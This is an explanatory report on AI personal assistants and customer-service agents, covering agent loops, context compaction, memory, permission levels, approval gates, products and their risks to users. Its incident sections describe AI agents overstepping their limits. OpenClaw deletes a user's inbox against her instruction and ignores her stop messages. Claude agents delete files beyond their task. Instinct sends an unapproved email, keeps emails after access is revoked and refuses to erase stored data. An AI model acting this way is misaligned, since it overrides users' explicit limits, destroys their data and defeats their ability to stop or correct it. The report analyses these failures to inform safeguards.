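# AI agents as personal assistants and customer service staff: deployments and risks to users

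## What assistants and service agents do that a chatbot does not

A chatbot, in the strict sense, is a program that can only reply to its user in text or speech. For several years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, most people encountered large language models (AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce more of it) as chatbots. They typed a question and decided for themselves what to do with the reply. Companies have since connected the same kind of model to email, web browsers, payment cards and customer databases. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions towards a goal, carrying them out through software and reading the results.

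People mostly encounter AI agents in two roles. A personal assistant acts for an individual across that person's accounts and devices, such as by sorting an inbox or booking a table. A service agent serves a company's customers under the company's rules, and may rebook a flight or refund an order. Both usually appear as a text box or a voice, so users can easily mistake either for a chatbot.

### Definitions of an agent

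No definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, according to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems. Developers had disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of the systems in the index and had reported external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people use through natural language. Its function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or several domains, in line with what that user expects. Gabriel and colleagues stress that an assistant not only takes instructions in natural language but also clarifies them and responds. The motion-planning software in a self-driving car also assists a person, but it falls outside the definition because it accepts only a narrow range of inputs.

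The definition requires an assistant to meet its user's expectations as well as plan and act for them. An assistant that books the cheapest seat may still fail if the departure is at five in the morning. A service agent fits the definition only in part, because it acts at a customer's request but on a company's behalf.

Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treated agency as a matter of degree. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

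- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without a concrete specification of how. "Move my flight to Friday" leaves open the hour, the airport and how much extra the traveller will pay.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. The words "as if" keep the definition clear of any claim about what the system wants.
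- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which a system's designers have built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long horizon. A new arrival day, for example, changes the hotel booking.

A good chatbot already scores well on some of these features, since it can turn a vague request into a detailed travel plan. It scores near zero on directness of impact, because a person has to carry the plan out. Directness is also the feature that product designers can most easily change. They can reduce it without affecting planning by adding a confirmation button before each purchase, or increase it by scheduling the agent to run overnight.

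### The loop

OpenAI's current personal assistants, which it calls dots, illustrate how an agent works. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday example in which a television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. In the loop, such a task would run roughly as follows.

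1. **Goal.** The user has asked the assistant to look out for savings, or the assistant's instructions tell it to look for ways to help.
2. **Plan.** The model writes out the steps: find the receipt, compare prices, read the policy, file the request.
3. **Tool call.** The model produces a request to run a piece of software, such as a search of the user's email for the receipt. The model itself only generates text. A program around it recognises the request and runs the search.
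4. **Result.** The program adds whatever came back to the text in front of the model. This may be the receipt, an empty list or an error message.
5. **Next step.** The model processes the whole record so far and produces either another tool call or a final message to the user.

Steps three to five repeat until the model stops requesting tools, or until the user or a built-in limit ends the run. Results can be images as well as text. An earlier product, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page lists as no longer available, took screenshots of a browser window, and the model used them to decide where to click and how to adjust after an error. Users of Gemini Spark, Google's personal assistant, can follow the loop in a panel beside each task that marks the completed, current and planned steps, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

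When an assistant works in a loop, a mistake at one step becomes part of the input for the next, whereas a mistake in a chatbot's reply goes straight to a person, who may notice it. If the email search brings up the receipt for an older television, the assistant will compare the wrong price and may then give the shop the wrong order number, and every later step will be consistent with the first error.

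Interrupting a loop is also more complicated than closing a chat window. According to Google, when a user stops Spark's browsing from the Chrome side panel, the assistant tries to work out how to continue. It may switch to a remote browser, pick a different tool or abandon the task. To cancel the task outright, the user has to press a different stop button in Spark's text box. The loop treats a blocked step as another result to respond to, which helps when a website is down but means the assistant may keep working on a task the user meant to cancel.

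A person also doesn't have to start each run. Users can schedule Spark to act at a set time or after an event, and Google gives the example of telling it to propose a new itinerary whenever a flight is delayed. Dots go further and look for things to do unprompted. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a journalist who had been sceptical of agents, described setting one up on a phone and then receiving useful observations from it without typing anything else.

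### Context window, compaction and memory

A model can process only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The window holds the user's request, the instructions from the company that built or deployed the agent, and the record of tool calls and results. A chat rarely fills the window, but an agent that opens several hundred emails can, because the full text of each email goes into the record.

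When space runs short, many agents use compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the record with a summary, usually written by a model. The summary loses detail, and some of what it loses may be important. For example, it may keep "the user wants the inbox tidied" but drop "but delete nothing until I have looked". One user of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, said it deleted her emails because compaction had dropped an instruction like this.

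Memory is information the software stores outside the context window and retrieves in later sessions. It takes several forms in current products. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ keeps details the user asks it to remember, such as a frequent flyer number. MacRumors' *Apple Unveils All-New Siri App Across iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate* (2026) reported that conversations with Apple's new Siri sync across a user's devices through iCloud. Spark also uses "skills", which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, such as booking travel.

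Some of the data an agent stores lets it act on a user's behalf. Spark's remote browser saves cookies, the small files by which a website recognises someone who has already signed in. Google keeps them between sessions for the user's convenience, so Spark can use an account in a later task without a new login. Spark also keeps files on the remote computer where it runs code. Users can delete both the cookies and the files, and Google recommends doing so after sensitive sessions. Stored data can remain after the connection it came through has ended, as happened with Instinct, another personal assistant.

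### Permissions and approval gates

Permissions determine which accounts an agent can use and which actions it can take. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes a comment by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, that few existing structures support intermediate permissions, even for human assistants. In her account, a human assistant either has full power to act, and so to defraud, or can do little of use. Most email accounts and bank logins still work this way.

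AI companies have built some settings between asking about every action and never asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for a connected app. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, but it must still ask before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" approves minor changes automatically, and "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. OpenAI warns that the last level carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Actions that may need additional review include sending messages, deleting files, changing security settings, making purchases and sharing health or financial information.

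These levels determine when the agent asks the user. The email provider or bank controls what the connection can access, so tightening a setting in ChatGPT doesn't change that access. A user who wants to end it has to disconnect the account.

A user can tell an agent to "check with me before you send anything", and the model will usually comply, but nothing compels it to. The instruction is only one piece of text among many in the context window. The model may mistake an earlier remark for consent, give more weight to later text, or continue from a summary that has dropped the instruction.

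An approval gate is a check outside the model. The program that runs the tool calls holds certain actions until the user agrees, and nothing the model writes can release them. ChatGPT, for example, shows an approval card that names the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny or allow it. Microsoft's assistant Copilot Cowork shows a dialog that previews the action and puts the specific verb ("Send", "Post", "Create") on the button, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*.

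It can be hard to tell from a product description whether an assistant has only been instructed to ask for approval or whether the software blocks the action until the user approves it. Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* announcement describes an assistant "designed to ask for consent" before it spends money or sends a message. Google writes that Gemini "is designed to ask" before it sends communications, changes data, makes purchases or submits web forms, and that its safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. The technology site Thurrott reported in August 2026 that online payments and other sensitive actions in Spark would always require human validation. Google's own claim is weaker, and users would do better to plan for the possibility that the assistant acts without asking.

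Even a real approval gate catches only the actions its rules classify as risky, and only on the routes it covers. A gate on the email tool does nothing if the agent can open the same mailbox in a browser. ChatGPT's approval card also sometimes lets users choose "Always allow", which lets later actions through without a prompt. Approval protects users only if they read what they are approving, and someone who approves forty actions a day will probably not read the later ones with much care. Microsoft tells Cowork's users to verify recipients and content before they approve, and says they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf.

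*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further safeguards for dots, including Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act. Safeguards that depend on supervision are less reliable for scheduled work. Google warns that if a Spark schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action.

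### "Move my flight to Friday"

Suppose a traveller with a Thursday booking types this sentence into each kind of system.

**A chatbot** replies with text, such as an explanation of how airlines usually handle changes, advice on where to click or a draft message to the airline. If it wrongly states that changes are free, the traveller can lose money by relying on that. But the booking stays the same until the traveller goes to the airline's site, which shows the real fee before payment.

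**A personal assistant** starts by searching email for the booking. It may find two, because the traveller also has a trip in March. It checks Friday on the calendar, opens the airline's site in a browser, signs in and compares flights. It then selects one, pays the fare difference and updates the calendar. It also reschedules the airport taxi if its instructions cover that. Microsoft gives a similar example for Copilot Tasks, in which the assistant times a ride to a flight and adjusts it after a delay.

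Most errors in this sequence can be corrected until the assistant submits the change on the airline's payment page. If it has chosen the March trip by mistake, a confirmation step before then gives the traveller a last chance to notice the wrong date. Some effects occur before submission, though. Google notes that Spark chooses which sites to visit and may share the user's name, contact details, files and preferences with them while it browses. Nobody can take back information that a website has already received. Other effects follow from the mistaken change, such as a cancelled taxi or an email to a colleague about a meeting that has not moved.

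**An airline's service agent** verifies who the customer is, looks up the reservation, reads the fare rules and calls the airline's own software to change the ticket and charge the card. It may also refuse the request or hand the customer over to a human employee (escalation). It needs fewer steps to carry out a request than an assistant that works through an inbox and a browser, and each step acts directly on the airline's records. The airline loses money if the agent waives a fee that the rules require, and the customer, who may never learn of the mistake, loses money if it charges a fee that the rules waive. The agent may ask "Shall I go ahead?" because the model has learned or been told to, but the question doesn't ensure that it waits for the customer's approval unless the airline's software enforces this.

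Each system also takes instructions from a different party. The personal assistant follows the traveller, within limits set by its maker and sometimes by the traveller's employer. Spark, for instance, has safeguards to recognise and decline certain prohibited tasks, and an employer's policies can override a user's settings in ChatGPT. The airline's agent follows the airline and grants the traveller's request only if the rules allow it. If a traveller says a change is urgent, a personal assistant ought to try harder to get it, whereas a service agent ought to check whether the fare rules allow for urgency.

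An agent that reads emails or web pages may wrongly treat text written by a stranger as an instruction, a failure that security researchers call prompt injection. A chatbot that reads such text may give a bad answer, but an agent may act on it with all the permissions its user has granted.

### The main products in late 2026

Personal assistants moved quickly into mass-market subscriptions in 2026. OpenAI presented dots on 29 September in *Introducing dots*, which describes them as "always-on agents". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out*, reported that each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. Meta's agent for the general public is called Muse. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan. Ortiz reported that dots can now sign in to websites through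 a password manager, and that Plus users in the United States can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. A new view shows background work and lets users stop or redirect it.

Google's Gemini Spark can reply to emails, cancel calendar events and delete files in a user's online storage. Google still describes it as experimental and does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Apple's assistant, Siri AI, finds information across messages, emails and photos and carries out actions in apps (Apple, 2026). Apple initially withheld it from iPhones in the European Union.

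Amazon's Alexa+ can reserve a restaurant table, order food and call an Uber, a company executive told Fortune (2025). Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, served over 300 million customers in 2025, according to the company's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). In May 2026 Amazon combined Rufus with Alexa+ to form Alexa for Shopping. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), the new assistant's Auto-Buy function buys a product automatically once the price falls to a target, whereas Scheduled Actions can fill a cart for the customer to review before checkout.

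| Product | Whom it works for | What it can touch | What it remembers | When it asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI dots | The user | Its own computer and browser; connected apps | The user's priorities; context across ChatGPT, Slack and Teams | Before sensitive actions, including purchases |
| Google Gemini Spark | The user | Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other apps; sites where the user has signed in | Sign-in cookies and files on its remote computer, until deletion | Before browsing tasks, and before it sends, buys or submits forms |
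| Amazon Alexa+ | The user | Reservations, rides and deliveries through partner companies | Details the user asks it to keep | Varies with the task |
| Apple Siri AI | The user | Messages, emails and photos; actions in apps such as Music and Reminders | Conversation history | Acts on the user's request |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | The user | Files, messages and posts | The state of a paused task | Before certain actions, including writing files |
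| Amazon Alexa for Shopping (retail) | The customer, inside the seller's own shop | Cart and purchases | Target prices and schedules | Auto-Buy: when the customer sets the price. Scheduled Actions: before checkout |

Alexa for Shopping falls somewhere between a personal assistant and a service agent. It looks for bargains for the customer, but Amazon owns the shop and sells advertising in it. In June 2026 Amazon announced an ad format that lets people buy through Alexa+ directly within the ad (*Order a pizza or buy concert tickets*, 2026). A customer who asks for the best kettle cannot easily tell how much an advertiser's spending influenced the answer.

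Outside retail, companies often buy their service agents from a supplier or build them on a supplier's model. OpenAI entered this market in July 2026 with Presence, a product for customer service and internal operations. CX Today's *OpenAI Launches Presence Amid AI Agent Safety Concerns* argued that businesses have to establish clear permissions before they let agents complete whole tasks, because the infrastructure for safe autonomy has not always kept pace. A single set of entries could not describe Presence, because an airline would connect its agent to reservations, a bank to cards and disputed payments, and a telecoms company to phone lines and tariffs. Each company would also decide what its agent keeps and when it escalates. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, has already changed its mind once about how much work to leave to human staff. Customers of these companies cannot choose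 "Always ask" in a settings menu.

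## OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and direct by text message. According to its documentation, it replies in apps they already use, such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The programmer Peter Steinberger built it with a community of volunteers. It came out in November 2025 and was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now develops it, and OpenAI is one of the sponsors.

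OpenClaw supplies the loop, the tools and the link to the messaging app, and the user connects a language model from a provider of their choice. The agent can run commands on its host computer, so it can reach almost anything the user can from that machine. Krebs on Security described OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show Risky Business, said there that far too many people install it on personal devices without first isolating it, for example in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the real one).

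With a subscription product such as OpenAI's dots, the company decides which actions require approval by default. An OpenClaw user has to make more of these choices alone, and may believe that typing a rule into the chat changes a setting.

### The incident

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Her job is to help make AI systems do what people intend, so the story of her inbox spread quickly. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, and for weeks it had handled a test inbox well. That success gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

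Yue then asked the agent to check her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, it was already archiving old email in some of her other accounts. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway, and carried on after she messaged it from her phone to stop. She wrote on X on 23 February 2026 that she "had to RUN" to the Mac mini as if she were defusing a bomb.

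Her screenshots, which Willison described with their times, support much of this account. They show the agent issuing bulk deletion commands and continuing after Yue objected. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent was posting the commands it ran, with its own comments. In one comment, it announced a "nuclear option" that would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for messages on a keep list. In another, it wrote "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

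In another screenshot, from after the incident, Yue tells the agent that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host", and the agent replies "I violated it", as IBTimes UK reported in *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number at more than 200. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* gives "hundreds", and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives "a huge chunk". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails and gives no figure. The posts Willison quoted give no figure either. A few hundred seems the best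 estimate. The loss may not have been permanent, since Gmail normally keeps messages in its trash for 30 days.

### Yue's explanation

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible because, according to OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction*, the software keeps recent messages intact and summarises only the older ones. On the test inbox, everything presumably fitted in the context window. On the real one, Yue's instruction from the start of the task was older than the latest search results by the time the software had to make room, so the summary could have kept the goal but dropped the limit she had set.

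Still, the screenshots don't show this happening. CoClaw, an unofficial site about the software, notes that OpenClaw's documentation doesn't establish Yue's exact setup or confirm that compaction caused the loss. The compaction summary would settle the question, but it isn't among the posts Willison quoted. Another possibility is that the instruction was still in the context window but the model gave it too little weight among thousands of lines of email. That would also fit the agent failing on its first large inbox after working for weeks on a small one.

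The agent's apology doesn't help identify the cause. Yue had just told it that it had deleted emails without her approval, and a model will tend to agree with such a message and apologize, whatever the cause was. The reply shows only that the agent could describe the rule after Yue had brought it up again.

Compaction can also make a chatbot lose an instruction. In this case, a chatbot would have given Yue a list of emails to delete without waiting for her to ask, but her inbox would not have changed.

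### A limit that existed only as text

Whichever explanation is right, the only safeguard against the agent deleting the emails was a sentence in its context window. The agent could delete emails the whole time, including during the weeks when it behaved well.

The simplest remedy would have been to withhold the power to delete email. Yue had asked for suggestions, which require an agent to read email but not to change it, and Gmail lets users connect outside software with read access alone. Google's servers would then have blocked the deletions even if the agent had lost all its instructions. However, the user would have to delete the emails by hand or grant more access later, which defeats part of the purpose of having an assistant.

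Approval gates are the next best option, and OpenClaw already had some. CoClaw mentions a component called Lobster, which runs no tools until the user has approved the plan of action. OpenClaw's release notes from that week also mention "exec approvals" for commands the agent runs on the host. It isn't known whether Yue had switched any of these on. Only a gate that covered host commands could have helped her, because the agent used them to reach Gmail.

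Josh Devon, commenting on the Krebs on Security article, argued that an agent will treat a prompt such as "confirm before acting" as a suggestion if deletion looks like the most efficient way to reach its goal. He was promoting an extension for OpenClaw that checks each tool call against written rules and blocks the forbidden ones. His explanation goes beyond the evidence, since Yue's agent may no longer have had the instruction. But rules of this kind work whether the agent ignores an instruction or has lost it, because they don't depend on what is in the model's context.

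OpenClaw's current documentation also describes a "memory flush" before compaction, in which the agent saves notes to memory so that they aren't lost in the summary. This should make it less likely that an instruction disappears, but the model still has to retrieve the note and follow it.

### A stop message that didn't stop anything

Yue's messages failed for a different reason. In February 2026, OpenClaw had a way to interrupt a running task. According to *Slash commands*, a page of its documentation from before the incident, the software immediately handled any message that consisted only of a command, without queuing it or passing it to the model. A user could type "/stop" or one of a few bare words. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* lists the words accepted before the change: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt.

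None of Yue's three messages was on the list. If her version used that list, the word "stop" alone would have halted the run, but "Stop don't do anything" would have counted as ordinary conversation. The software would have either held such a message while the model was busy with the deletions or passed it to the model to interpret. It isn't clear from the screenshots which of these happened. The design is poorly suited to emergencies, because alarmed people tend to write more than one word.

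The developers responded within days with a test version, 2026.2.24. It added the stop phrases "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", along with stop words in other languages, according to release notes from OpenClaw (2026). It also accepted trailing punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" The notes don't name Yue, but the additions clearly resemble her messages. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* currently lists all three of her phrases.

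The software still requires the whole message to match a phrase on the longer list, so "don't delete anything else" would go to the model as ordinary text. The current list also lacks "wait", which was on the old one.

OpenClaw also changed how it handles those ordinary messages. Version 2026.4.29, from April, made "steering" the default, according to changelogs-info (2026), a site that collects release notes. A message sent during a run now reaches the model at its next step. Users can choose other settings, under which a new message either waits for the run to end or aborts it and starts a new one. Steering allows the model to change course but doesn't force it to, and the model can't respond until the current command has finished. If that command is a loop that deletes emails until none are left, the message may reach the model only after the emails are gone.

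A dependable stop control would work without the model and would also end any processes the model had already started. OpenClaw's stop phrases work without the model, but its documentation tells users to ask the agent to kill background processes, so stopping those still depends on the agent. Yue finally stopped her agent by killing the processes on the computer itself, which met both conditions but required her to be in the room.

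### Two later deletions

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, had deleted 48,218 of his working files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes what happened. The developer had asked Claude Code to make and test fixes on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten related tasks went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the folders holding his working files. When Claude Code cleaned up the test environment, it followed the pointers and deleted the working files. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something. The story is based on his own Reddit post, which is no longer available.

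In this case the agent seems to have kept the instruction. It was trying to delete test files, as it should have been, but was wrong about where they were, so better compaction would have made no difference. An approval gate might not have helped either, since a request to clear the test folder would have looked reasonable to the person approving it.

The other case, from November 2026, involved William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, he found a message from Claude saying that it had accidentally deleted his syllabus for that autumn and a set of class notes from 2023, and that nobody could restore them, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026). But Baude recovered the files through the online storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's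 *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

The cause of Baude's loss is unknown. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, noted that neither the model nor the interface it used to access his files had been made public. There is no sign of compaction, or of a rule against deletion that could have dropped out of the agent's context. In all three cases, the agent had permission to delete far more than its task required. The usual safeguards would have helped to different degrees.

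| Safeguard | Yue's inbox | The developer's files | Baude's notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access | Would have prevented the loss, because the task needed no changes | Would have protected the originals | Would have protected the syllabus, which was not part of the task |
| Approval gate | Would have held the deletions, if it covered commands on the host | Useful only if it showed where the pointers led | Would have held the deletion until he came back from lunch |
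| Undo | Probably available through Gmail's trash | Badly damaged: the agent also deleted the saved versions in Git, the developer's version-control system | Worked, through Dropbox |
| Stop control | Would have limited the damage | Hard to use within 103 seconds | No help, because he was away |

For anyone relying on backups, it matters where they are stored. The developer's saved Git versions were on the same computer as the files, within the agent's reach, while Dropbox kept Baude's earlier versions on its own servers.

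### How supervision changes with experience

Yue extended her agent's access after weeks of good results, and the developer's ten successful tasks may have reassured him in the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published five days before Yue's posts, offers some evidence on how common this is. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude, both in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and through the service other companies use to build on Claude, where it can see only individual tool calls.

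By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

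Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. On this view, new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within about five months. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Interruptions also don't always mean that the agent was going wrong. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions came because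 Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The study is less informative about personal assistants. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software work, which is unusually easy to supervise because they can test and review code before they release it. Once an assistant has sent an email, testing or review comes too late. The Claude Code figures also come from interactive sessions, with a user available to interrupt, whereas people often want a personal assistant so that they can do something else. The interruption rates also do not measure whether users intervened in time. Yue's approach was close to the one Anthropic attributes to experienced users. She noticed the problem and intervened within minutes, but this had no effect until she reached the computer.

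The data from other companies' agents cover a wider range of uses in less detail. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent, so an average over the sample is weak evidence about agents that manage inboxes.

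Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in fewer approval prompts, but its usage figures suggest that many people would switch them off if they could. A compromise for an email assistant is to let it read and sort messages freely and require approval only for deleting or sending them. If the software also groups the deletions into one list, the user might have few enough requests to read them all.

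## Instinct: an unapproved email and data kept after disconnection

Instinct is a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, a start-up that Noah Shinn founded in 2025. Shinn had previously been a research scientist at Sierra, which makes service agents. Instinct drew wide attention in Silicon Valley in August 2026, while it was still invitation-only. Heath (2026) wrote on 21 August, in *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing*, that Instinct and Elon Musk's Grok Bot were dominating the author's social media feeds. The two incidents below became public at about the same time.

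Users text, call or email Instinct much as they would a human assistant. It has its own virtual phone and computer, which it uses to open web pages and apps and operate them directly, according to Dotson (2026) in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*. It can call a restaurant or a doctor's office, and it can exchange files with the Instinct assistants of a user's friends. Users can also connect their own accounts and devices. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* lists email, messaging, calendars, audio, location and screen contents. Neely (2026), in *Instinct invite*, described getting a morning news briefing, help with the inbox and unprompted suggestions, some of which "genuinely caught me off guard".

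Instinct passed 100,000 users within weeks of its launch, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026). On 28 September the company announced that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, four times its valuation a month earlier. Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), which introduces an interview with Shinn, put recent user growth at 10% to 11% a day, enough to double the user base in about a week. It also reported that users were spending at a rate of over $1 billion a year on purchases and bookings through Instinct, about half of them for travel. Instinct itself is free and has disclosed no revenue. Shinn plans to take a commission from merchants and has ruled out advertising.

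### The email Stanton didn't approve

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was among the early testers. In August she wrote on X that Instinct had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first", according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*. She told the assistant that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email. Only disconnecting it was sure to prevent a repeat, because the assistant could no longer send from her account.

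Instinct sent the email from Stanton's own account, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. The message therefore looked as if Stanton had written it. Instinct also has its own email address, and using that would have suggested to the recipient that the message came from an assistant.

Her post doesn't reveal why it happened. She evidently expected Instinct to check with her. If she had told it to, the model failed to follow an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did when it deleted her email. If she had only assumed it would, Instinct may have treated the email as an ordinary part of a task she had given it. An approval gate on sending would have held the email for her approval in either case. The company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, but that is too vague to show whether it added such a gate or only gave the model firmer instructions.

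Huxiu's account of Shinn's interview describes two separate safeguards. One screens what comes into the system from outside, and the other checks what the assistant is about to do, including whether the action is based on something the model made up. The second safeguard could stop an email that contains an invented fact. It would stop an accurate, harmless email that the user hadn't approved only if it also checks for consent.

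### Vo's inbox summary

Three hours after Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, it sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked why, the assistant replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches.

When a user links Gmail to an outside product, Google gives the product a token, a string of characters that represents the user's permission. The product's servers send the token with each request for emails, and Google checks it before sending the emails back. The product never needs the user's Google password.

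Revoking access cancels the token, so Google refuses any later request, but it does not delete emails that Google has already delivered. The company behind the product may still hold copies as full text, search index entries, summaries in the assistant's memory, and backups. Only that company can delete them, and it has to find them all. It also has a practical reason to keep them, because the assistant can search its own index much faster than it can download years of email for each question.

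Instinct more likely kept copies of Vo's emails than continued to read her account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* notes that the Google connection was off and that, according to press reports, the last stored email dated from before Vo disconnected. If Instinct had still been reading her account, newer messages would probably have turned up. The assistant's explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can describe its storage plausibly without having inspected it. For the same reason, the assistant's use of the phrase "plain text" doesn't prove that the company stored the emails unencrypted.

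The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked", but the evidence doesn't support this. A user can test a similar case by disconnecting the account, sending it a distinctive email and asking the assistant about that email. If the assistant can describe it, the connection is still working or the assistant has another way into the mailbox.

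Retained copies are a less alarming explanation than secret access, but they still expose users, because anyone who broke into the company's servers could read the email of people who thought they had left the service. Chatbots also store user data, but usually this is text that users chose to paste into a chat. An assistant connected to an inbox may copy thousands of messages that its user never selected, many written by other people.

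Another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct refused when he asked it to erase the Gmail data it had stored, according to Captain Compliance. The company has since added a deletion tool to the settings. Before that, users who disconnected Gmail apparently had no obvious way to delete the data Instinct had already stored.

### The licence and the revised privacy policy

Criticism of Instinct's terms of service spread at the same time, largely through screenshots on X. The terms gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce, publish, distribute and modify users' materials, among other things, and to use them to train AI models. The documents also covered screen captures, cursor movements and keyboard input, and let the assistant make agreements that bind the user.

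An email service needs a licence to copy messages so that it can store and display them, but the licence doesn't need to last forever or cover publication. Companies often write such clauses more broadly than they intend to use them, so the wording is not evidence that Instinct published anyone's email. But a user who has agreed to an irrevocable licence is in a weak position to object to a later use, and the people who wrote to that user never agreed to the licence.

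The company revised its privacy policy on 26 August, two days after the technology site TechCrunch reported the testers' complaints. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) rules out training AI models or targeting advertising with information received directly from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Outside AI companies may process this data for Instinct but may not train on it. The policy allows training on most other information, including messages to the assistant and records of clicks and keystrokes, unless the user opts out.

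The word "directly" may narrow the exclusion a good deal. As written, the exclusion covers an email that arrives through the Google connection, but it doesn't clearly cover the same email if the user forwards it to Instinct or the assistant reads it off a screen. A cautious user would therefore opt out of training even if most of their sensitive material is in Gmail.

The policy treats disconnection, deletion and training as separate matters, each with limits of its own.

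| What the user does | What it affects | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnects Google | Instinct's access to the account from then on | Copies Instinct already holds |
| Requests deletion of Google data | Information collected through the Google connection | Information that reached Instinct in other ways |
| Opts out of training | Training on the user's information from then on | Models already trained, other product improvements, and training on material flagged for safety review |

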